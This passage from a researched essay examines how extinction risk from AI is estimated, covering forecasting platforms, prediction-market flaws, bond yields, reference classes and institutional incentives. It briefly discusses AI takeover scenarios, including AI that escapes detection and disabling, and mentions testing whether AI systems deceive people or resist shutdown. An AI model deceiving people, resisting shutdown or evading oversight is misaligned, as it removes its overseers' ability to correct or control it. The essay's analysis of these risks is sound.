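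The two questions can have different answers. For example, an expert might think there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't. That expert should expect 34% of the panel to say "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%). At least one respondent admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because in 2030 it can count the panellists' votes, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also said that the error doesn't affect its main findings. Both points are fair, although it would have been best to ask both questions.

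If we treat 23% and 28% as rough probabilities anyway, and assume that the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because medians from different scenarios don't strictly combine this way. It is lower than the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament and higher than the superforecasters' 2%.

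The institute's account of the ninth wave doesn't include a question about extinction. If the tournament's ratios still held, extinction would make up between a fifth and a quarter of that 4% to 8%, or roughly 1% to 2%. But those ratios came from different people four years earlier, and nobody on the panel has endorsed the resulting estimate.

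## Open forecasting platforms and market prices

Anyone can forecast human extinction on two popular websites, Metaculus and Manifold, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chooses who joins its panels. Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write.

In 2017, a Metaculus user called jzima posted the site's main question on human extinction, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* About 1,800 people had answered it by October 2025.

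| Question | Site and date | People | Crowd figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | Metaculus, October 2025 | About 1,800 | 1% |
| Will the human population fall by at least 10% in any five years by 2100? | Metaculus, October 2025 | 413 | 33% |
| Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct? | Metaculus, October 2024 | 70 | 1% |
| Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100? | Manifold, June 2026 | 814 | 14% |

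The last question comes from the Manifold user James Dillard. Its 14% covers only extinction from AI, while the Metaculus 1% covers extinction from any cause, so the two figures contradict each other. At a constant rate, 14% by 2100 is about 0.2% a year and 1% is about 0.014% a year. The lower rate is close to that of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

Part of the difference may come from how the sites calculate a crowd figure. Metaculus shows the median forecast, giving recent forecasts more weight. On its question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median among 70 people was 1.0% but the mean was 13.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) The median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In January 2025, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* showed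 a range of 0.1% to 8% around its median of 1%.

Manifold's figure is a price that rises when people buy Yes shares and falls when they buy No shares, so traders who stake more have more influence. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That is a good record for elections, but an error of 4 points would be four times the Metaculus estimate.

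There seems to be no real-money market on human extinction. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets for monitoring risks on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, with $3.8 billion in trading, but the largest category is geopolitics.

### Metaculus's chain of questions

In October 2018 a Metaculus user started the Ragnarök series, which splits the route to near-extinction into steps. Forecasters first estimate the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, which is the 10% fall in population in the table above. They then estimate the chance that a given hazard, such as AI, is the cause if a catastrophe happens. A third question asks whether a catastrophe with that cause would reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying the answers gives

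P(near-extinction from AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(95% fall, given an AI catastrophe)

The latest available forecast for the first question is 33%. In August 2025, Metaculus showed 22% for the third question. If AI causes one in three catastrophes, the chance of near-extinction from AI is 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.22, or about 2.4%.

A 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people alive. On a separate Metaculus question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that, if the population fell below 400 million, humanity would die out within 20 years. This lowers the estimated chance of extinction from AI to about 0.5%, which is consistent with the 1% for all causes.

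The match may be a coincidence, because the forecasts for the individual links change a lot. Eight months earlier, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) put the third link at 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. Using that figure doubles the result to 1.1%, which is higher than the site's direct estimate for all causes combined. Different people also answer each question, so the product of their answers may not match any forecaster's view.

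The series' creator published a set of results in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, last updated in September 2023. They use a different average, which gives more weight to forecasters with better track records:

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
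| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | – |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These figures imply that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity more often than not, while a nuclear one would do so about one time in fifty. The near-extinction column adds up to 3.66%, but the text of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives a total of about 1.9%. That total must be wrong, because AI alone accounts for 3.39%. It is probably left over from an earlier version.

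*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that Metaculus contradicts itself. At the time, the site's direct extinction question stood at 0.3%, while the chain gave 12.16% using ordinary medians, or 3.66% using the weighted average. But those two totals are for a 95% fall in population. Multiplying them by the later 22% gives 2.7% and 0.8% for extinction, which are about nine times and just under three times the direct answer.

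### Why a bet on extinction never pays

Traders should push the price of a bet on human extinction towards zero whatever its true probability, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Suppose the true chance of extinction by 2100 is 5%, and an exchange sells a contract that pays $1 if it happens. A fair price for an ordinary event with that probability would be 5 cents, but a buyer of this contract gets nothing if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes this as a question where "you can never win by betting Yes". A No contract bought for 95 cents pays $1 in every future where its owner is alive, so traders should favour No even if the true chance of extinction is 50%.

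The long wait also discourages trading. A trader who buys No for 95 cents would earn 5 cents by 2100, a return of about 0.07% a year, whereas 95 cents invested at 3% a year would grow to about $8.50. A trader who wants 3% would pay at most 11 cents for No, and a selfish trader would pay nothing for Yes. The exchange needs $1 from the two sides together to cover the payout, so with real money the trade would probably never happen.

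Manifold's 14% is far from zero because people there bet play money, often for fun or to express a view. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong user says that such prices "trade more like opinion polls". That seems right, so the 14% deserves about as much trust as a poll of 814 people who chose to answer.

Points don't solve the problem. Metaculus scores forecasts with logarithms: a forecaster gets the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, and a score closer to zero is better. (The site's actual formula rescales this.) If the true chance is 5%, an honest forecaster and one who says 0.1% can expect these scores:

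| Forecast | If humanity survives | If humanity dies out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 | −0.35 |

The honest forecast has the better average score only because the average includes the outcome in which humanity goes extinct and nobody is left to see the scores. If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better, and one who said 0% would have a perfect score. The Forecasting Research Institute faced the same difficulty when it designed its 2022 tournament.

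One Metaculus user made this point half-jokingly, calling the lowest possible forecast the "optimal strategy". Readers of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* disagreed about whether anyone forecasts this way. One reader estimated a chance of around one in 10,000 that a given user will be alive in 2100, that the site will still exist, and that the user will still care about the points. Such a weak incentive gives users little reason to lie or to forecast carefully. The 1% is therefore best read as the opinion of volunteers, many of whom have practice at forecasting.

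### Attempted repairs

Paying interest on open bets makes a long wait less costly. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gives the example of someone who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 and sees the price drop to $0.25. If the exchange pays interest on a position's current value, this trader earns it on $250, not on the $500 invested. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how much such payments improve accuracy. For extinction they help only the No side, because buyers of Yes would be dead if they were right and could not use the interest.

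Another approach is to bet on events that people will live to see. *AI Doom Markets* lists Manifold questions such as whether there will be a military operation to slow down AI development by 2030, and notes that many of them attract little trading. Scrooge McDuck proposes markets on smaller death tolls from AI, on the theory that disasters become rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. These bets can pay out, but forecasters still have to extrapolate from the smaller disaster to extinction. Suppose a market price implies a 4% chance of an AI disaster with a million deaths. If each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, the chance of killing all 8.2 billion people is 0.27%. If each increase cuts the probability to a third, the chance is 0.05%. The market price doesn't show which assumption is right, and an AI that takes control may not cause any medium-sized disasters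 first.

Forecasters can also bet on what a later panel will say. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, for example, is about what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. Its creator promises to poll experts on this in 2100. In September 2025 the price was 38%, but only 17 people had traded.

Even a perfect panel's estimates would be too low on average, because the panel can meet only if humanity survives. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, so the overall chance of extinction is 25.5%. Humanity is more likely to survive if the risk is 1%, so panels that knew the true figure would give an average estimate of 17%.

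*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a faster version, which pays forecasters as soon as someone else has made a later forecast. Each forecaster earns more the better they predict that later forecast, compared with the forecast before theirs. Forecasters earn the most by being honest if the later participant is honest and has seen enough additional evidence. This method has the same weakness as the reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% but expects the later participant to say 0.1% earns more by saying 0.1%.

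Loans avoid the payoff problem because the pessimist gets the money first. Suppose a sceptic lends $100 and is repaid only if humanity still exists in ten years. Ignoring ordinary interest, a borrower who believes the chance of extinction is 5% should accept any repayment below $105.26, which is $100 divided by 0.95. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet like this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 and gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. At 2% real interest, Yudkowsky's side is a good deal only for someone who puts the risk above about 35%, so the bet puts a limit on each person's belief but doesn't give a precise estimate.

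The main weakness of these loans is that the borrower might not repay. A 5% risk of extinction over ten years justifies only about half a percentage point of extra interest a year, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences in interest rates between safe and risky borrowers.

### Interest rates as a forecast

An ordinary loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies, so the huge market in government bonds might contain information about extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, made this argument in January 2023. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information.) They use the equation

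r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive, and σ is how strongly they prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. People who expect to die soon or to become far richer have little reason to save. Less saving leaves less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more, and both expectations should therefore raise r.

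The British Treasury's formula for its discount rate has the same structure. The Treasury calculates r from a value it chooses for catastrophe, while Chow and colleagues observe r and infer that value from it.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. Such growth is not certain, so the paper also includes a model with uncertain dates. Each year AI may become "transformative", meaning as important as the industrial revolution. If it does, the main version of the model has a 15% chance that AI kills everyone and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%.

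| Chance of transformative AI | 30-year real rate in the model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 3.9% |
| 45% by 2043 | 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 15.8% |

The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years.

Their result is much less informative about extinction. Raising the probability that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% increases the model's interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A high interest rate could therefore mean that investors expect either great prosperity or extinction.

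A low interest rate is more useful than a high one, but only as evidence against very high estimates of extinction risk. An extinction rate of h a year adds about h to the interest rate. Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI over a century would therefore add 0.1 percentage points, and Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" in a decade would add at least 1.05. Even assuming no transformative AI, the model overshot the real 2022 rate by 1.2 points. An error of that size could hide the entire effect of Hubinger's minimum figure.

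### Bond yields in 2026

The American 10-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it had risen to 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If fear of extinction explained the entire 1.3-point rise, investors would now put the risk at about 12% over ten years, close to Hubinger's figure.

There are more ordinary explanations for the rise in interest rates since the pandemic. In a March interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin attributes it mainly to central banks fighting inflation, and says companies borrowing for data centres are probably adding to it. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but Halperin considered it far too low for a market that expected 30% growth.

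The 30-year Treasury yield, unadjusted for inflation, reached a 52-week high of 5.664% on 5 October, four weeks after AI company staff spoke publicly about extinction. It had fallen to 5.295% by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The timing is at most suggestive of a link, since this yield also rises when investors expect more inflation.

### Evidence and objections

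The evidence that growth raises real interest rates is fairly good. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses data from dozens of countries to show that real rates are higher where forecasters expect faster growth. But expected growth explains at most 27% of the variation in any of the paper's tests, and usually far less.

There is almost no direct evidence on extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show that bond traders respond to a danger that would kill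 everyone at once. Chow and colleagues also describe the Cold War evidence inconsistently. In the January post they say people who feared nuclear war saved less, but in the November paper they describe the surveys as linking that fear to higher saving.

As with the Treasury's discount rate, a catastrophe that leaves survivors should have the opposite effect to extinction. Someone worried about both might not change their saving, in which case bond prices would reflect neither worry.

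Growth may not raise rates either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI creates wonderful new products, people could still value an extra dollar highly once they are richer, so they would have good reason to save. The economist Caleb Maresca has published models with opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that one-year rates could rise to 10–16% as households compete for wealth that will give them control of AI labour. In a newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If the newer model is right, hopes of an AI boom could cancel out the effect of a substantial fear of extinction on interest rates.

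Defenders of the bond argument say that investors who spot a mistake can profit by correcting it. Chow and colleagues estimate that if rates ought to be three percentage points higher, investors could make at least $1 trillion by betting against American government bonds. But such a bet pays only if other investors change their minds before the disaster. If AI kills everyone without warning, the investor never collects, like the buyer of a Yes contract. Borrowing and spending now avoids this problem, although few people can borrow enough to move the bond market.

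Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026) examines bond prices around 30 release dates of new AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated in the 17 cases where Metaculus users moved their AGI forecasts earlier. By contrast, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that rates rise around the release of models that anyone can download.

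In a simple model, the average fall could mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. It could also mean that investors expected slower growth. The first explanation is hard to believe because the cuts add up to 2.93 points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.93% a year, or about a quarter per decade.

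Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether changes in the probability of extinction could fully explain the bond price movements. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. Something other than extinction risk probably affected prices too. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron suggest that good news about AI makes the American government look better able to pay its debts, which would lower its borrowing costs even if investors never thought about extinction.

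## How the choice of reference class moves the figure

Anyone who takes a starting probability from a reference class has to choose the class, and that choice can change the answer thousands of times over before anyone looks at the evidence about AI itself. Suppose someone wants a starting figure for the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone within fifty years of its invention. These are some of the comparisons they might make:

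| Past cases | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survival of the genus *Homo* for 2 million years | Below 0.006% |
| Survival of *Homo sapiens* for 200,000 years | Below 0.06% |
| 81 threatening inventions, none of which killed everyone | 0.6% |
| Threatening inventions grouped into nine categories | 5% |
| Large animals, averaged over the arrivals of eight great ape species | 6% |
| Large animals after humans arrived | 50% |

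The highest figure is almost 9,000 times the lowest.

### Humanity's survival so far

The first two rows are based on *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), in which Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimate how high the natural extinction rate could be, given that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the rate were constant at 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be exp(−200,000/87,000), or about 10%. At 1 in 14,000 a year, it would be exp(−14.3), or about 1 in 1.6 million. They conclude that the true rate is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second.

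The 10% is the chance of surviving this long if the rate were that high. It is not the chance that the rate is that high, which also depends on what you believed before looking at the record. A longer record gives a lower limit. Fossils from Morocco suggest that our species is 315,000 years old, which lowers the first limit to 1 in 137,000. Using the 2 million years of the genus *Homo* lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

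The obvious objection is survivorship bias. Any species that lasts long enough to date its own fossils may find a long and reassuring record of survival, however dangerous its past was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that species facing a high extinction rate would not usually look back on a long history. If species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, and science took a million years on average to appear but could appear at any time, the few species that developed science would do so very early, after about 1,000 years. Our 200,000-year history is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. In this model, even the worst possible survivorship bias weakens the limits on that rate by less than a factor of two.

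The reply fails if no species could develop science in under 200,000 years, because every species able to ask the question would then have survived at least that long, and its survival would be no evidence of a low extinction rate. But at an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. So this objection is persuasive only if you think it even less likely that science could ever appear early. The archaeology suggests that the time needed isn't fixed. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

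Extinction rates for other mammals are a useful check, because humans could still have observed those extinctions. The highest mammal estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well below the upper limits for humans.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over the whole period, so it excludes new technology such as nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the chance of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit.

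Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a simple formula that puts the yearly chance of a failure at about 1/(3n) after n years without one. For 200,000 years of natural hazards, this gives about 2 in a million. For the 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to his paper, it gives 0.4%, more than 2,000 times as much. Applied to the four years since the release of ChatGPT, it would give 8%. A shorter record raises the figure even if the danger is the same, so for a new technology the formula mostly reflects how few years of observation there are.

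Baum also doubts that humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards is very reassuring. A volcanic eruption that hunter-gatherers survived in scattered bands could badly damage a civilisation that depends on global food trade. This is a good objection to using the record to estimate the risk of civilisation collapsing, since civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years. The objection is weaker for extinction, because people now live in more places and have far more ways to survive.

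### Past technologies

People have feared many inventions, and none has ended humanity. A rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace's version adds one imaginary safe invention and one imaginary disaster to the real cases, so after n safe inventions and no disasters, the chance that the next invention is a disaster is 1/(n + 2). In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a survey of reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, Freitas-Groff adds half a case of each, which gives 1/(2n + 2).

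The formula is easy to use, but someone has to decide what counts as a trial. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like disaster. His results for the first fifty years after an invention imply a count of 81. When he grouped the inventions into distinct categories, the count fell to nine. The last two rows of this table apply the same formulas to narrower definitions:

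| What counts as a trial | Trials | Half-case version | Laplace's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Each category of threatening invention | 9 | 5% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons only | 1 | 25% | 33% |
| Machines more capable than people | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Every row uses the same history, but someone who sees AI as one more alarming invention gets about 1%, while someone who thinks nothing like it has ever existed gets 50%. With no trials to count, the 50% comes entirely from the imaginary cases, so it is the formula's starting value rather than a finding.

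The record also rules out little. If each category had a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have a 1% chance of surviving nine of them. Freitas-Groff considers the half-case figures too high for AI, and closer to an upper limit, because they ignore everything else we know, including humanity's long survival. This reasoning is sensible if AI is a typical threatening invention, but most people who worry about AI deny that it is.

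### More capable species

Many alarming arguments about AI compare us with the animals that lived in a place before humans arrived. About half of very large animal species, such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out shortly after humans reached them. Counting genera (groups of related species) instead of species raises the share to 67%.

Freitas-Groff points out that humans may be a special case. The other seven living species of great ape don't seem to have driven anything to extinction, so if the class is "arrival of a great ape", the average is 50% divided by eight, or about 6%. If it is "arrival of a primate", there are about 450 species and the average is 0.1%. The same set of extinctions therefore supports 50%, 6% or 0.1%, depending on how many other species the forecaster counts. Other primates could be included because they are clever too, but chimpanzees were never the most capable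 thing on the planet, as humans are now and a superhuman AI would be.

The figure also depends on which species are counted as victims. Each mammal predator introduced to an island raises the chance that a given bird species there dies out by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters have no measurable effect. Projections suggest that humans will have wiped out about 16% of today's mammal species within a century.

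A reader commenting on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that extinct human species might be the closest comparison, since they competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same food and territory. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 species in our genus died out because of us, or around 6%. He thought the evidence was too unclear to include, because climate change may have caused most of these extinctions and some groups interbred with *Homo sapiens* rather than simply dying out.

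He also left out conquered peoples. Linguists expect 90% of minority languages to disappear, but the speakers' descendants often live on in a larger society. Conquered peoples are more relevant to losing control than to extinction. In several of his classes, the more capable group takes a large share of the resources much more often than it kills everyone. His starting figures for the share of human resources that AI will control range from 5% to 60%. He stresses that AI could control resources while people still decide what it does with them, so these figures are not probabilities of existential catastrophe either.

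### Freitas-Groff's weights

To combine the classes, Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species, then to other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Past technologies, existing AI systems and faulty products get much less, because it isn't obvious which examples in them are most like an AI catastrophe. Among products, for instance, manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, but the chance of dying from recalled meat is about 2 in 10 billion.

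For a fifty-year period, the species class averages 6.7% and the class of other threats 0.005%, so using only the species class gives a figure about 1,200 times that from using only the other threats. His overall average is 3.75%, so the species class can have at most 56% of the weight, because 0.56 × 6.7% is already 3.75%.

The type of average also changes the figure. The 3.75% is an ordinary weighted mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and so gives small ones much more influence, is 0.03%. Across different weights and methods, Freitas-Groff's figures for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough and says his own final estimates are higher than these starting points.

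### Failed predictions of doom

Past warnings are another reference class. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists Thomas Malthus's forecast of a population disaster, the Y2K bug and a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". If a hundred people have predicted the end of the world and all were wrong, the half-case rule gives the next prediction a 0.5% chance of being right.

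That figure is as sensitive to the count as the one for inventions, and the class groups unlike cases. Malthus expected famine, not extinction. Y2K caused little damage partly because programmers spent years fixing the bug, so the warning arguably succeeded. The list also could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

A reference class of past disasters gives a very different picture from one of past predictions. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, 11 events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year, or about one in five centuries. At that rate, the chance of another event that deadly by 2100 is about 14%, between the superforecasters' 9% and the experts' 20% in the 2022 tournament. This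 record is not evidence that a disaster could kill everyone, but it does show that dismissing all warnings of mass death would be a mistake.

Failed warnings are a good reason to give the next one less weight, but they don't show that the danger is small. Suppose you put the risk from AI at 1% before hearing any warnings. If people are twice as likely to warn of a danger when it is real, a warning should raise your estimate to about 2%. If they are just as likely to warn when there is no danger, your estimate should stay at 1%. The Guardian similarly concedes that "a serial doom-monger" can still be right.

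### The comparisons behind the published figures

Few institutions that have written about extinction name a reference class for it. The Green Book based its 1% partly on British death rates, so its cases were individual people. Stern's team named no class for its 0.1%. BCA Research seems to have used everyone ever born, the reference class used in the doomsday argument.

RAND relied on geological and astronomical records for volcanoes and asteroids but used no reference class for AI. Insurers start from past losses where they can, but those losses include no extinctions.

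The technology comparison is clearest in the economic forecasts. RBC's most likely scenario treats AI as comparable to electricity, and the Dallas Fed's researchers expect it to add slightly to growth that has been steady for 150 years. Both assumed that AI will probably behave like earlier inventions, though neither used a rule of succession. This may well be right about incomes, but it presupposes that AI is not a new kind of danger.

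Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency in a reference class, and then adjust it. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' figure for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Counting nine categories of invention instead of 81 inventions also multiplies a base-rate estimate by about eight. Nobody reported using that method, and the match is surely a coincidence, but a gap that large could come entirely from how people count past cases.

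### Why specialists prefer causal arguments

Many AI specialists think none of these classes fits, partly because asteroids and earlier inventions have no goals of their own. On this view, if the mechanism is new, a forecaster should study it instead of counting old cases. Freitas-Groff accepts that the absence of goals is a serious difference. One reader of his survey found such differences "overpowering" and worried that the figures would create a false sense of security.

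Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a causal argument that leads to a number. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

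Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 90% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the probability of doom is 66%. At 50% each, it is 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish that, since four safeguards that each work 82% of the time bring the risk down to about 0.1%. But each 82% has to hold after the earlier safeguards have failed. If powerful AI exists, hasn't been banned and has goals that conflict with ours, it is much harder to be 82% sure that people would catch every dangerous system. The model also covers a few thousand years, and its definition of "doom" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, so its figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction by 2100.

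### The record of causal arguments

Defenders of base rates reply that persuasive stories about mechanisms have often been wrong. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) examines the forecasts of Yudkowsky, who puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at close to 100%. Besides the early prediction about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky expected his own team to be able to build artificial general intelligence before 2010. Garfinkel calls his record "at best fairly mixed" and advises people not to defer to Yudkowsky too much.

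Reassuring arguments have also been wrong. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. Causal models can also give estimates as far apart as those from different reference classes, as with the two estimates of the pandemic risk from influenza research.

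A related complaint is that nobody can test these arguments in time. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. It is fair to demand testable predictions from anyone who claims to be nearly certain. But some parts of the case can be tested now, such as whether AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, and it would be odd to ignore those results because the final step can't be tested safely.

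Psychologists have good evidence for starting with base rates rather than the details of the case. Freitas-Groff quotes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that this approach is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" when people apply both methods with equal skill. That evidence comes from problems with an obvious reference class and checkable results, such as how long a project will take. It is much less clear that the advantage carries over when people can't agree on the class.

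The tournament results support both sides a little, since simple formulas beat individual forecasters overall but specialists beat superforecasters on AI questions. The specialists' expertise may be less useful for predicting what very capable AI would do.

### What makes one class better than another

Critics accuse forecasters of "reference-class tennis", in which they merely trade rival reference classes. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others. Several tests can tell them apart. The cases in a good class share the mechanism that could cause the outcome, and someone would have survived to count each case whichever way it ended. The class's average also shouldn't change much when its definition changes slightly.

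Humanity's survival record is a good reference class for natural hazards, because the same processes operate today, but a poor one for AI, which poses a risk through different processes. Past technologies are more relevant to AI, but the estimate changes eightfold when inventions are grouped into categories instead of counted individually. Failed prophecies are the weakest class, because they have little in common except that someone was worried.

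The species class is probably the best of the four for AI. It concerns what happens when something more capable arrives, people can observe the extinctions, and forecasters can learn from how the rates vary. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of the large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had longer to adapt. If the analogy holds, the danger depends heavily on how suddenly superhuman AI appears, which specialists can investigate. But the high figures all come from the effects of one species, humans, and no other species designed humans the way people are designing AI.

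Freitas-Groff recommends using a base rate only as a starting point for an argument. The choice of class would still matter a great deal. Suppose two people agree that the evidence about AI is ten times more likely if AI will kill everyone than if it won't, but they count earlier inventions differently. One counts 81 inventions, starts at 0.6% and ends at about 6%. The other counts nine categories, starts at 5% and ends at 34%.

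## What each institution gains or risks by publishing a figure

The choice of reference class alone can change an estimate many times over, so money, reputation or fear of blame can easily influence the result, even when no one is being dishonest. Public records show who funds most of the institutions that write about extinction, but rarely why they published or left out a particular number, so the last column of this table is mostly inference.

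| Publisher | Who pays | Main readers | Likely cost of a wrong extinction figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCA Research | Subscribers | Investors | Almost none |
| Government departments | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators | Blame for alarm or for neglect |
| Insurers | Policyholders | Customers and regulators | Almost none, unless they base prices on it |
| RAND | Mostly US federal agencies | Officials | Lost reputation and perhaps lost contracts |
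| Forecasting Research Institute | Charitable foundations | Policymakers and donors | Lost reputation and perhaps lost grants |
| AI company staff | Employers, partly in shares | Colleagues, investors and the public | Ridicule, or trouble with the employer |

No institution can expect events to show clearly whether its estimate was right. Humanity's survival counts against a high estimate, but often only slightly. Suppose you think a 10% and a 1% chance of extinction in the next ten years are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, your confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to 48%. Only institutions that publish extremely high estimates run much risk of embarrassment. If the choice were between 70% and 1%, survival would cut your confidence in the 70% estimate from 50% to 23%.

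BCA sells research, and a striking number attracts attention. That could encourage high figures, though no public evidence shows that it influenced BCA's. Investors don't seem to be asking for such figures. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, told Axios that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings".

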